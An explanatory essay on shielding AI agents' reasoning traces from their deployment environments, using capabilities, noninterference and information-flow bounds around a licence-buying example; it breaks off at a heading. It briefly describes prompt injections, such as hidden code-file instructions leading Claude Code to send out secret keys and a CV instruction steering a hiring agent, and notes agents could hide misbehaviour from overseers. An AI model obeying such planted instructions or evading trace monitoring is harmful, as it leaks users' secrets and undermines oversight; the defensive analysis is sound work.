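# Can deployment environments be built so they cannot read or exploit an AI's internal reasoning?

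## What an environment can see of an AI's reasoning, and what it can gain

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search the web, write to strangers and spend money on a user's behalf. Most current models also write text for their own use before they act or answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often contains information the agent would withhold from the people and programs it deals with, such as the highest price its user will pay or its fallback plan.

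Capabilities and information-flow control are two established computer security methods for keeping information from parties who should not have it. Both are decades older than today's agents. Whether they can guarantee that an agent's environment responds only to the agent's actions depends first on what information the environment can access and what it could gain from accessing more.

### The parts of a deployed agent

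Suppose a small firm uses an agent to buy a software licence. The agent relies on a model, a very large set of numbers that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually runs on its own servers. For each word it produces, the model carries out a long calculation that never appears as text. This calculation and the reasoning trace together make up the agent's internal reasoning, but the trace does not always match the calculation. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers, so someone who reads a trace learns a good deal about the reasoning but not everything.

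The firm or its supplier operates the software around the model. This software sends the model instructions, receives its output and carries out the actions the output requests. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, then writes a request to a weather tool. The software runs the tool and returns "20°C, sunny", and the model resumes its earlier reasoning and answers. The weather service needs only the query about Paris, not the reasoning behind it.

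Tools like that one are part of the agent's environment, which is everything that receives the agent's actions and responds to them. The environment also includes users, other agents, the host machines that run the agent's commands, and counterparties such as the seller of the licence. It may also obtain verification artifacts, which are the proofs, certificates, test results and logs produced by checking an agent or its plan. A certificate that the agent never spends above $1,100 would reassure the firm, but it would interest the seller even more, because it reveals the agent's spending limit.

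### Who holds the trace

The companies that run the best-known commercial models keep the reasoning trace and do not show it to customers. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. The customer's software receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. It also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it sends back unchanged so that the model can continue where it stopped. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement for GPT-5.5, except that the customer also sees how many output tokens (the word fragments that models write in) were used for reasoning, which was 1,024 of 1,186 in a sample response. The encrypted copies can be sensitive, since Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered 182 credentials from copies that developers had put online.

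By contrast, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), returns the chain of thought as readable text in a separate field. The customer's software then has the whole chain of thought, and only that software's code controls who else can see it.

The separation between an AI's reasoning and what its environment can read can be minimal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, each agent writes a single reply in two parts. The part marked "public" holds its offer and a short message, and the part marked "private" holds its reasoning and its beliefs about the other side. If a programmer mistakenly forwarded the whole reply to the other side, or wrote it to a log the other side could open, the private part would be exposed.

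### What a seller gains by reading the buyer

The firm cannot solve the problem by withholding information from its agent. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would know how far to push. AI agents already negotiate sales like this. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents bargain on behalf of about seventy people for a week in its Project Deal experiment, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

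To see how much can be at stake, suppose the firm's ceiling, the highest price its agent may accept, is equally likely to be any of the 16 multiples of $100 from $100 to $1,600. The licence costs the seller nothing to supply. The seller names one price, and the agent accepts if it is no higher than the ceiling.

A seller who cannot see the ceiling has to weigh a higher price against the risk of a refusal. At $800, nine of the 16 possible ceilings lead to a sale, so the seller expects to earn $800 × 9/16 = $450. At $900, eight ceilings lead to a sale, and the expected earnings are $900 × 8/16 = $450. Every other price brings in less. A seller who can read the ceiling charges that amount, always makes the sale and earns $850 on average, the mean of the possible ceilings.

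| What the seller knows | Price | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost in failed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | $800 | $450 | $225 | $175 |
| Only the odds | $900 | $450 | $175 | $225 |
| The exact ceiling | The ceiling | $850 | $0 | $0 |

Compared with the $800 price, a seller who reads the AI's reasoning gains $400. Of this, $225 comes out of the buyer's share and $175 comes from sales that would otherwise have fallen through. Reading therefore increases the total gain from trade, because more licences are sold, but the firm gets none of the increase.

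Experiments with real models, under rules close to the example's, support this. Erdogan and colleagues had ten models play both buyer and seller. When the seller made the first offer and the buyer could only accept or refuse, all ten models earned more as sellers if they saw the buyer's exact value than if they knew only whether a profitable price existed. When GPT-5.1 played both roles and each side could see the other's figure, the opening seller's share of the gains rose from 68.8% to 97.3%.

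In the looser bargaining of *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), however, the side that knew less did better with all five off-the-shelf models. Both sides submitted offers at the same time over as many as six rounds. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew the buyer's limit took 29% of the gains, while a buyer that did not know the seller's limit took 70%. The uninformed agents opened with extreme demands, while the informed ones opened with modest demands and settled. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in simulated car sales, where sellers who received a ranking of the buyer's priorities described them accurately in their traces and then conceded on them.

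This is little reassurance, because nobody had trained those models to bargain for profit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer, it shifted prices in its favour by about 45% of the available gains when it knew the seller's limit, and by 12% to 21% when neither side knew the other's. A seller who expects to read many buyers' reasoning has a strong incentive to train a model to bargain for profit, so the full $400 is the sensible figure to plan around.

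### Reading, inferring and predicting

An environment can exploit an agent's reasoning in three ways. For example, a seller could read the agent's reasoning to find the most it will pay, infer that limit from how the agent behaves, or predict what the agent will do by running a copy of its model.

A seller can gain by inferring an agent's ceiling from its behaviour, without reading its reasoning. Suppose the seller may make a second offer after a refusal. It opens at $1,200 and drops to $600 if the agent refuses. Against an agent that accepts any price up to its ceiling, this earns an expected $600, well above $450. But an agent that anticipates the price cut can refuse the first offer and wait. If it judges perfectly when to wait, no sequence of offers earns the seller more than $450 on average. An agent therefore has some control over what a seller learns from its behaviour, but not over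 what a seller learns by reading its trace.

Experiments also show a difference between inferring a secret and knowing it. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with a simulated trader and had to infer its limit price, urgency and manner from its offers and messages. The researchers then helped some of the models by giving them the best inference that the evidence allowed, or the hidden facts themselves. For Claude Opus 4.7, the inference closed 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy, and the hidden facts closed the other 99%. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 18% and 82%. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, gained little from either.

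A counterparty can also get private information by asking the agent for it. In one test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used Honda at an asking price of $15,000 and has been told not to reveal that the owner would take $12,000. In the opening message, the buyer asks for the lowest price the agent would take. If the agent answers truthfully, it reveals the $12,000 figure, however securely its reasoning trace is handled.

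A seller with a copy of the model can predict how an agent will tend to haggle without seeing its reasoning trace or relying on an accidental disclosure. The seller can try out offers on the copy beforehand, under many different price ceilings, and learn how the agent's haggling tends to vary with the ceiling.

An environment is isolated if the agent's reasoning and verification artifacts can affect the environment's responses only through the agent's actions. Isolation prevents the environment from reading the reasoning or artifacts directly. The environment can still make inferences from the agent's actions, including refusals and indiscreet answers, and isolation does not stop a predictor.

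### Who wants to read, and who should

Counterparties are the obvious readers of an AI's reasoning traces, but competitors and ordinary attackers want them too. Competitors want traces because a model can learn from another model's reasoning. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on a larger one's exposed reasoning scored about twice as high, on average, as one trained only on the larger model's answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported attempts to extract their models' abilities. Ordinary attackers want the other information a trace contains, such as passwords, personal data and tool output.

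Graders, the programs or models that score an AI's behaviour during training, do not use its reasoning trace to sell or steal anything. But if their scores depend on the trace, training pushes the model towards traces that score well, whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer.

Overseers, by contrast, should be able to read the reasoning trace. An overseer is a person or system authorised to check the trace for signs of misbehaviour, which may appear there because a model may write down a plan before carrying it out. Hiding the trace from everyone would protect the buying agent from the seller, but it would also help a misbehaving agent avoid detection by the people responsible for it.

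### A sandbox turned round

Isolation protects an AI's reasoning from its environment, but the usual security worry about agents is that they will cause harm. A good sandbox confines a program so that it can't harm anything outside, including the user's own files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, includes a case where tighter confinement would have helped. Instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through a network command that it could run without asking permission.

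Limits on an agent's actions and protections for the privacy of its reasoning can fail separately. A sandbox might reliably stop a buying agent from touching any file or spending money without approval, while the agent's messages to the seller include its reasoning trace as an attachment. Another agent might keep its reasoning entirely private and still delete the firm's accounts.

Protecting a program from its surroundings is also an old problem, and it is hard when the surroundings include the computer the program runs on. Mobile agents, for example, are programs that move between other people's machines. In 2000, *A Public-key based Information Management Model for Mobile Agents* proposed a way to protect their code and data against forgery and erasure by a hostile host. The scheme left the agent in plain text, so the host could still read it.

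### The attacker and the two tools

From here on, the attacker is therefore someone who controls part of the environment but not the machine that runs the model. That part could be the seller's software, a web page, a tool, another agent, or a host that executes the agent's commands. The attacker can keep everything the agent sends, measure how long the agent takes to reply, and choose responses that draw out more information. The attacker cannot read the memory the model runs in or tamper with the software that separates the trace from the outgoing message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes a similar attacker, who plants content in web pages, documents and tool outputs without access to the model's internals, but it also treats the model as untrusted.

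This excludes dishonest data centre operators but includes other customers whose jobs share the same hardware, as long as they don't control the machine. Defending against a dishonest operator requires special hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) surveys this approach, called confidential computing.

A defense against this attacker can use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and give their holder the right to use it. A component without a capability for the trace cannot open it, however cleverly someone has written or corrupted that component. The part of the system that communicates with the seller would hold a capability for the message channel but not for the trace.

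Information-flow control labels data, keeps the labels attached as programs process it, and checks them before the data leaves the system. For instance, it can keep a user's location from reaching an outside network until a program has anonymised it. Access rights alone don't stop the buying agent from disclosing its price limit, because the agent is allowed to know it. Information-flow control can, by checking what the agent sends out.

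## What it means for an environment not to depend on reasoning

Judging capabilities or information-flow control requires a precise statement of what they should achieve. One candidate is noninterference, a computer security property dating from 1982, which holds when changing a secret changes nothing that a given observer can see. A useful AI agent cannot satisfy noninterference in its original form. A modified version suits agents better, but an agent can satisfy it fully and still reveal a great deal.

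### Two runs that differ only in the secret

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer system as a machine that several users share. Users enter commands that change the machine's state, and each user sees output that depends on that state. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that, for any sequence of commands, the second group must see the same output if the first group's commands are deleted and the machine is run again from the same starting state.

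Suppose Alice can create, change and delete a file, and her commands must not interfere with Bob. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine must always report to Bob that it does not exist, whatever Alice has done since. Even a "permission denied" message would break the rule, because Bob could infer that Alice had created the file.

Later researchers often compare two runs with different secrets instead of deleting commands. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) uses a version in which a system has noninterference if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. For the firm buying a software licence, this would mean running the agent once with a ceiling of $700 and once with $1,300, changing nothing else, and comparing everything the seller receives.

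However, varying the ceiling is not enough to protect a reasoning trace. McLean pointed out in *Security Models and Information Flow* that the 1982 definition protects only secrets that enter a system from outside. A program that generates a cryptographic key from a public starting number has no secret input, so it could print the key on a public screen and still satisfy the definition. A reasoning trace is like that key because the model generates it, often from a public web page and a routine instruction. The two runs must therefore differ in the trace itself, not only in what the user told the agent.

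### Why a useful agent fails the test

If the agent's reasoning could not affect the seller at all, the seller would receive the same messages whatever the agent concluded. An agent with a $700 ceiling and an agent with a $1,300 ceiling would have to give the same answer to an offer of $1,000, so either the first would overspend or the second would miss a good purchase. Only an agent that follows a fixed script, and so has no use for reasoning, could meet this requirement.

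Older systems have the same difficulty. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives two examples. An election must publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker reveals something about the password each time it rejects a wrong guess.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) considers noninterference too strong a target for language model agents, because any word fragment the model reads or writes may slightly affect any later one. The paper instead estimates how many bits of information flow from each part of a prompt into the output. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the hiring agent to recommend a $200,000 salary. About 82 bits flow from that instruction into the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria.

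Isolation allows the reasoning to influence the model's actions to any degree, but blocks every other route from the reasoning to the environment. It does not require anyone to trace influence through the model in this way.

### Replaying the same actions with different reasoning

A tester can separate those routes by comparing runs in which the agent acts identically. Suppose the firm records every message its agent sent during one negotiation and when it sent each one. The tester resets the seller's software to its starting state and replays the messages on the same schedule, but replaces the stored reasoning trace with a different one. The real trace might mention a limit of $1,300 and the substitute a limit of $700. If the seller's software responds differently, it has some access to the trace, perhaps through a shared log.

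The isolation condition is that this never happens. For any two pieces of reasoning r and r′, any timed sequence of actions a, and any starting state e of the environment:

P(responses | set reasoning to r, set actions to a, start in e) = P(responses | set reasoning to r′, set actions to a, start in e)

"Reasoning" here includes the verification artifacts, such as a certificate of the agent's spending limit. Swapping one such certificate for another must not affect the environment either, unless the agent sends the certificate to the seller as one of its actions.

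Fixing the starting state misses leaks that happened earlier. If the seller read the trace of last week's purchase and wrote down the ceiling, a tester can change this week's trace without changing the seller's price. The condition holds even though the seller profits from the old trace. Isolation therefore has to begin when the secret first exists, which may be long before the negotiation.

The environment also has to include everyone the seller deals with. Tschantz and colleagues describe how Google could pass a private detail about a visitor to an advertiser, whose response changes the ads Google shows. A study of Google that held the advertiser's messages fixed would miss this. Similarly, the firm's log-analysis supplier might receive the trace and sell a summary of it to the seller, and only a test of the supplier and the seller together would reveal the leak.

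### Causes and correlations

In the replay test, the tester chooses the agent's reasoning rather than just observing it, because a seller's prices can match that reasoning even if the seller never reads it. Suppose a newspaper reports that the firm has just raised $50 million. The agent's trace mentions a comfortable budget, and the seller, who reads the same newspaper, raises the price. Over many such purchases, traces that mention comfortable budgets will be correlated with high prices. But if the tester replaces the trace with one about a tight budget, the seller still quotes the high price, so the isolation condition holds. A seller that runs a copy of the agent's model can also set prices that match the agent's reasoning without access to the trace.

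A breach requires a causal dependence as well as a statistical one. McLean illustrates this with a system that must record each value in a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The public file always matches what the audit file held a moment earlier, yet the audit file has no effect on it. Tschantz and colleagues formalized this by proving that a system has interference exactly when changing its secret inputs, while holding its public inputs fixed, has a causal effect on its public outputs.

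This makes it possible to look for leaks by experiment, as researchers already do with online advertising. In one study Tschantz and colleagues discuss, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for characteristically Black names brought up more ads containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names. To run a similar test, the firm could replay the same messages several hundred times, choose at random which of two traces to store each time, and compare the prices it gets with each trace. A consistent difference would be strong evidence of a leak.

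Finding no difference would not prove isolation. Tschantz and colleagues showed that no analysis based only on a system's inputs and outputs can soundly certify noninterference, because a system that behaved well in every trial might still react to a trace that nobody tried. The firm cannot inspect the seller's software, so any guarantee has to come from how the firm limits which of its own programs can open the trace and what those programs can send out.

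### Chance, silence, delay and go-betweens

Noninterference comes in several variants, and a negotiating agent needs most of them.

Probabilistic noninterference applies when responses are random. Suppose the seller's software quotes $800 or $900 with equal odds, but quotes $900 nine times in ten if it can read that the ceiling is high. Both prices are possible in either case, so a test that checked only which prices can occur would miss the leak. The isolation condition detects it by comparing how often each response occurs.

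Termination-insensitive noninterference ignores what an observer learns from whether a program finishes or hangs. Software tools commonly check for this weaker property because the stronger one would require them to work out which loops end or to reject many harmless programs. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that programs that produce output as they run can leak more this way than the usual justification assumes, which is at most one bit per run, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. One of their example programs prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret. The last number printed is the secret, yet the standard tools accept the program.

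An attacker can provably do no better than this kind of exhaustive count. This limit protects a 64-bit key, which could take 2^64 steps to reach, but not a price ceiling with 16 possible values.

Agents can leak through this route too. CaMeL is a defence that labels the data an agent handles and blocks actions that would break a policy. Whether it blocks an action can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that CaMeL's labels do not cover the retry loop around it, so an attacker can repeat the attempt and extract the whole secret bit by bit. Their own theorem about agent programs is also termination-insensitive, meaning it does not count what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The simplest precaution is to treat silence as one of the agent's possible actions and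 count what it reveals.

Timing-sensitive noninterference also covers when events happen. Suppose the agent refuses an offer far above its ceiling within 2 seconds but takes 20 seconds to refuse one just above it. The wording is the same, but the longer delay shows the seller that the second offer is close to the ceiling. The isolation condition treats the delay as part of the action, so this is information revealed by the action, not a failure of isolation.

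The load on a shared processor is different because it isn't part of any action. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes a program that sends a 0 by giving up its turn on the processor immediately and a 1 by using the whole turn. A second program on the same machine reads the signal by measuring how long it waits. Another customer's program could measure an agent's workload in the same way, even if nobody meant to send a signal. If the environment's responses changed because of that measurement, the isolation condition would fail.

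Intransitive noninterference covers information that may travel only through an approved intermediary. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The unencrypted side of the device may influence the network only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

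In the buying agent's case, the go-between is the software that passes approved actions to the seller. The agent's reasoning is allowed to affect the seller only through this software. Rushby notes that deciding what the go-between should let through is a separate problem.

Intransitive noninterference was hard to define correctly. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, and Rushby argued that a central theorem in the best later treatment was also incorrect, so he had a computer check his own proof. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later adapted the definition to operating system kernels and applied it to the seL4 kernel in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*.

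### Actions as the approved release

Passing an action to the seller is declassification, the deliberate and limited release of information derived from a secret. A payroll program does the same when it publishes the average of secret salaries.

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, discusses a rule for such programs called delimited release. The programmer marks certain expressions, such as the average salary, as approved for release. The program is then secure if any two lists of salaries with the same average lead to the same public output. The isolation condition has the same form, with the agent's actions in place of the average. If the actions are the same, any two pieces of reasoning must lead to the same responses from the environment.

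Isolation inherits a weakness from delimited release, which permits a program to publish anything that an observer could in principle work out from the approved values. If a programmer approves the release of a reversibly scrambled copy of a secret, the program may also print the secret itself. Similarly, if the firm counts any text its agent sends as an action, the agent can paste its whole trace into a message to the seller and still satisfy the isolation condition, because the trace contains nothing that the message doesn't.

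The firm therefore has to list in advance what counts as an action, and the list should be short. It might allow the agent to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer in multiples of $100. A trace that reached the seller as an attachment would then be a leak, because attachments are not on the list.

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens and when. A policy that covers only some of these can fail. Suppose a policy lets a shop's software record four digits of a customer's 16-digit credit card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who picks them. An attacker who can pick the digits can collect all 16 in four purchases by choosing a different four each time.

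The list of actions determines what the buying agent may release, and the go-between determines where that information may go. A timing rule might withhold the delivery address until the seller has committed to a price. But if the seller can ask the agent anything and expect an answer, the seller controls which part of the secret the agent reveals.

### How much the actions can give away

Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach does not cover what people infer from information they are authorised to have. Isolation does not prevent such inference from an agent's actions either, but does limit it.

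Let S be the secret, here the firm's ceiling, and let T be the transcript of all messages in both directions. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If sixteen ceilings are equally likely, the uncertainty about S is log2 16 = 4 bits. The mutual information I(S; T) is the average number of bits by which reading the transcript reduces uncertainty about the secret.

Suppose the negotiation has n rounds. In round i, the seller sends a message Qi and the agent replies with an action Ai. The chain rule of information theory divides the total among the individual messages, counting for each one only what it adds to the messages before it:

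I(S; T) = Σ I(S; Qi | earlier messages) + Σ I(S; Ai | earlier messages and Qi)

Every term in the first sum is zero if the seller starts with no information about the ceiling and isolation holds. The seller can then base its next message only on the conversation so far, its own unrelated information and chance, so the message cannot add information about the ceiling.

Each term in the second sum is limited by the agent's choice of actions. If the agent has mi possible actions in round i, its choice among them conveys at most log2 mi bits. Therefore:

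I(S; T) ≤ log2 m1 + log2 m2 + … + log2 mn

This is a form of the standard result that one bit of communication can never reveal more than one bit of information (*Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)*, 2015). *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) proves this for each direction of a conversation separately, so the seller's own messages do not raise the limit, however long they are. If the seller already knows something about the ceiling, the same sum limits how much the conversation can add.

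Leakage is easier to measure for the ceiling than for the reasoning trace, because the ceiling stays fixed while the trace changes in response to what the seller writes. If the seller names a price of $950, that figure will probably appear in the trace, and the trace and the transcript will then share information that came from the seller. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) argues that only information flowing from the secret to the observer should count as leakage, which excludes this kind of feedback.

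The limit is useful only if the agent has few possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a single fragment can carry log2 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, which is four times what the seller needs. Delays also add to the number of possible actions. If the seller can distinguish eight delays before a "yes" or "no", the agent has 16 possible replies, and one reply could be enough to identify the ceiling.

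### Four truthful answers

Suppose the firm has done everything right, so that the seller cannot read the trace, every reply arrives after the same delay, and the agent may answer only "yes" or "no". The agent still answers truthfully, and its ceiling is $1,100.

The seller asks whether the agent would pay $900. It says yes, which leaves the eight possible ceilings from $900 to $1,600. It says no to $1,300, which leaves four, and yes to $1,100, which leaves $1,100 and $1,200. When it says no to $1,200, the seller knows the ceiling is $1,100 and charges that amount.

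Each answer had two possible values, so four answers could reveal at most 4 bits, and they revealed all 4. The isolation condition held throughout, because the seller would have responded the same way to the same answers whatever the trace contained. As in the credit card example, the policy limited how much information each answer revealed but let the other side choose which information that was.

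The firm still loses money when the seller gets fewer answers. The table shows the seller's expected earnings, averaged over the 16 ceilings, if it asks the best possible questions and then names one final price.

| Truthful answers | Ceilings sorted into at most | Seller expects | Gain from the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 group | $450 | – |
| 1 | 2 groups | $600 | $150 |
| 2 | 4 groups | $719 | $119 |
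| 3 | 8 groups | $800 | $81 |
| 4 | 16 groups | $850 | $50 |

If the seller can ask only one question, it does best by asking whether the agent would pay $1,200. It then charges $1,200 after a yes and $600 after a no, and earns the same as it did earlier by making those two offers in turn. The first answer is worth the most to the seller, so a firm that limits its agent to a few answers still loses much of what it was protecting.

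Preventing follow-up questions would slow the seller down. If it had to submit all its questions in advance, each in the form "Would you pay this much?", it would need 15 to be sure of finding the ceiling. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* proves that an attacker with a fixed list of questions can eventually learn as much as one who adapts each question to the last answer. The fixed list is longer by a factor of at most the number of different questions available.

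The agent can do better by declining every question about its budget with the same reply, whatever its ceiling, so that the replies reveal nothing about the ceiling. It still has to accept or refuse offers, and each decision can reveal up to one bit.

Measuring a leak by its average number of bits can also understate it. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret 32-bit number. The first reveals the entire number an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, which averages about 4.2 bits. The second always reveals the last five bits. The second leaks more on average, but someone who sees its output has only a 1 in 134 million chance of guessing the number, compared with at least 1 in 8 for the first.

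Limiting the number of possible replies also protects against a lucky guess. A seller that has heard one yes-or-no answer can prepare one guess for "yes" and one for "no", so it can be right for at most two of the 16 ceilings. After three answers it can be right for up to eight, and after four it can be right for all 16.

### The argument that isolation is possible

The case for building isolated environments rests on four premises:

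1. Designers can withhold the authority to read an agent's reasoning from everything in its environment.
2. They can track whatever derives from the reasoning, and release it only on purpose.
3. They can close the remaining channels, such as timing and shared hardware, or put a limit on what those channels carry.
4. An environment that receives no reasoning cannot exploit it.

If all four are true, designers can build deployment environments that respond only to what an agent does.

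The system has to track the reasoning as well as withhold authority, because the program that turns the agent's decisions into messages has to handle the reasoning and could pass some of it on by mistake. The system also has to track any warning or report that overseers write, since these derive from the reasoning.

The system can treat everything the model writes as secret and let only the listed actions out. Tracking then doesn't require software to work out which words of the trace influenced which action, a task that Štorek and colleagues show to be difficult. This approach is crude, and secrecy depends heavily on the list, because any action it permits can carry information from any part of the reasoning.

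If designers close every remaining channel, the isolation condition holds exactly. If they only limit the channels, the environment's responses may still depend slightly on the reasoning, and the bits that escape add to those that the actions reveal. In the licence example, a single escaped bit could be worth up to $150 to the seller. Whether such a leak is tolerable depends on the secret. One bit reveals very little of a long cryptographic key but a quarter of the price ceiling.

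The claim that an environment cannot exploit reasoning it never receives is true by the definition of isolation if "exploit" means responding to the reasoning by some route other than the agent's actions. It is false if "exploit" means profiting from what the agent knows or is about to do. The seller with four questions profited in full without receiving any reasoning, and a seller with a copy of the model may not need to ask. Isolation therefore does not guarantee that the firm's ceiling stays secret.

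## Capabilities: withholding the authority to read

On an ordinary computer, nothing stops the programs that run beside an agent from reading its reasoning. If the agent's software saves the reasoning trace as a file in the user's home directory, any tool running under that user's account can open it, whether or not it needs to. The case for isolation assumes that designers can restrict this access.

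In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the problem with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two file names. Because the user could have named any of their files, cp needs access to all of them. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same effect, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to cat already open. Cat therefore needs access only to those two files, although current systems still run it with all of the user's authority.

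### Authority that travels only along references

The object-capability model makes every program work the way cat could. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the underlying design in 1966, and its rules are short:

1. A new component starts with only the references that its creator gives it.
2. A reference identifies a resource and also carries the permission to use it. No component can make a reference by guessing or calculating one.
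3. A component can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds.
4. A message may contain references, and whoever receives the message then holds them too.

Alice can send Bob a reference to Carol only if she holds references to both Bob and Carol. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this requirement makes confinement possible, because a transfer can't connect two components unless a path already connected them. Creating a new component can't connect them either, since it starts out connected only through its creator.

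So if no chain of references links a component to the reasoning trace at the start, the component can never open the trace, whatever messages are sent. This is true even if the component is malicious or buggy, because the argument relies only on the references, not on what any code does with them. If a chain does exist, the references are enough to establish only that the component might gain access.

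The underlying system has to enforce the rules. A C++ program can turn a number into a pointer to memory, which amounts to forging a reference. Java programs can communicate through shared global variables without sending each other messages. Neither language meets the model's conditions unless someone removes those features.

The rules also govern references, not information. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access to a resource, from authority, which includes whatever a program can achieve through others. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends Bob copies of its text, Bob has authority to read it but not permission. Likewise, a seller can read a copy of the trace without a capability for the original, or guess the firm's $1,100 ceiling without any capability.

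### The buying agent as a reference graph

The firm's buying agent needs at least a model host, a tool runner, an overseer and a tool, such as the seller's ordering program. The model host runs the model and stores the trace. The tool runner uses the tool to carry out the actions the model requests. The overseer reads the trace to look for misbehaviour. Suppose the model host holds references to both the trace and the tool runner, the tool runner holds a reference to the tool, and the overseer holds a read-only reference to the trace.

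An attacker who took over the overseer could read the trace but could not send it anywhere, because the overseer's one reference only lets it read. The model host can reach both the trace and the tool runner, so it could include a reference to the trace in a request to the tool runner, either by mistake or because a web page had misled the model. The tool runner could then pass that reference to the tool.

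The firm can close this path by placing a proxy between the model host and the tool runner. The proxy accepts only the actions on the firm's list, forwards them as plain data, and returns the replies as plain text.

| Component | References it holds | Can it open the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | Trace, go-between | Yes, by design |
| Overseer | Trace (read-only) | Yes, by design |
| Go-between | Tool runner, model host's inbox | Only if the model host sends it a reference, which its code discards |
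| Tool runner | Tool, go-between's inbox | Only if the go-between fails |
| Tool | Tool runner's inbox | Only if the go-between fails |

The firm now has to trust the go-between instead of the tool runner or the tool. The go-between can be a short program because it only compares each message with a list.

The model host can still send information through its choice of action. The list allows counteroffers at 16 prices, plus "accept" and "refuse", so each message can carry log2 18, or about 4.2 bits. An attacker who controlled the model's output could reveal the firm's ceiling in a single message by counteroffering exactly that amount.

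The designer also has to know which references each component starts with. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can safely type in financial data because no wires come out of the box. The firm can get the same assurance by getting the tool's code from the supplier and starting a fresh copy itself, because it then knows every reference the copy has. If the tool already runs on the supplier's website, the firm can't know what the tool is connected to and can only limit what it sends to the tool.

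Capabilities also allow temporary access. If the firm wants a log-analysis supplier to read traces for a month, it can give the supplier a reference to a forwarding component and disconnect that component afterwards. This stops further reading, but the supplier keeps anything it has already copied.

### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine cannot enforce multilevel secrecy. Under this policy, which military systems use, programs with a low clearance may send information to programs with a high clearance, but not the reverse. The buying agent's situation is similar because the tool's replies may reach the model host, but the trace must not reach the tool.

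Boebert's attack exploits the high program's permission to read data from the low program. The low program takes a capability that allows writing to its own memory and stores it where the high program may read it. The high program retrieves the capability and uses it to write secrets into the low program's memory. In the buying agent's case, the seller's tool would return a price quote with a write capability attached, and a misled model host would use that capability to send back the trace.

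Miller and Shapiro answer with a component they call a data diode. It holds a single number and has two references, one that can only write the number and one that can only read it. The low program gets the writing reference and the high program gets the reading one. Because the diode accepts only whole numbers, the low program can't send a capability through it. The diode works without anyone inspecting or altering either program. KeySafe, a design for the capability operating system KeyKOS, enforced the same policy across a whole system.

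The reply concedes part of Boebert's point. Someone who sees only the diode's references can tell that it connects the two programs, but not what it passes between them. They would have to know its code to conclude that it passes only numbers. Boebert was right that the arrangement of capabilities does not enforce the policy by itself, but a few lines of trusted code can fix this without a different kind of machine. The go-between does the same job for the buying agent, so it must strip references from both requests and replies.

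The stronger claim, that capability systems can't confine programs at all, persisted for decades on little evidence. Miller and colleagues quote a work in which Paul Karger calls the inability "fundamental" and, eight pages later, describes how KeyKOS achieves confinement. Richard Kain and Carl Landwehr made a similar claim in 1987, citing only Boebert's paper as support. Boebert later called that paper "no more than an offhand remark" and said its historical significance was that it had prompted Kain and Landwehr's.

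Miller and colleagues also quote a criticism from a paper on Java security, that any code with a capability must be trusted to take proper care of it. They reply that designers can deny such code any way of communicating with outsiders. That works for the overseer, but a model host that couldn't communicate with anyone would be useless, so this criticism is harder to dismiss for AI agents.

### A kernel with a machine-checked proof

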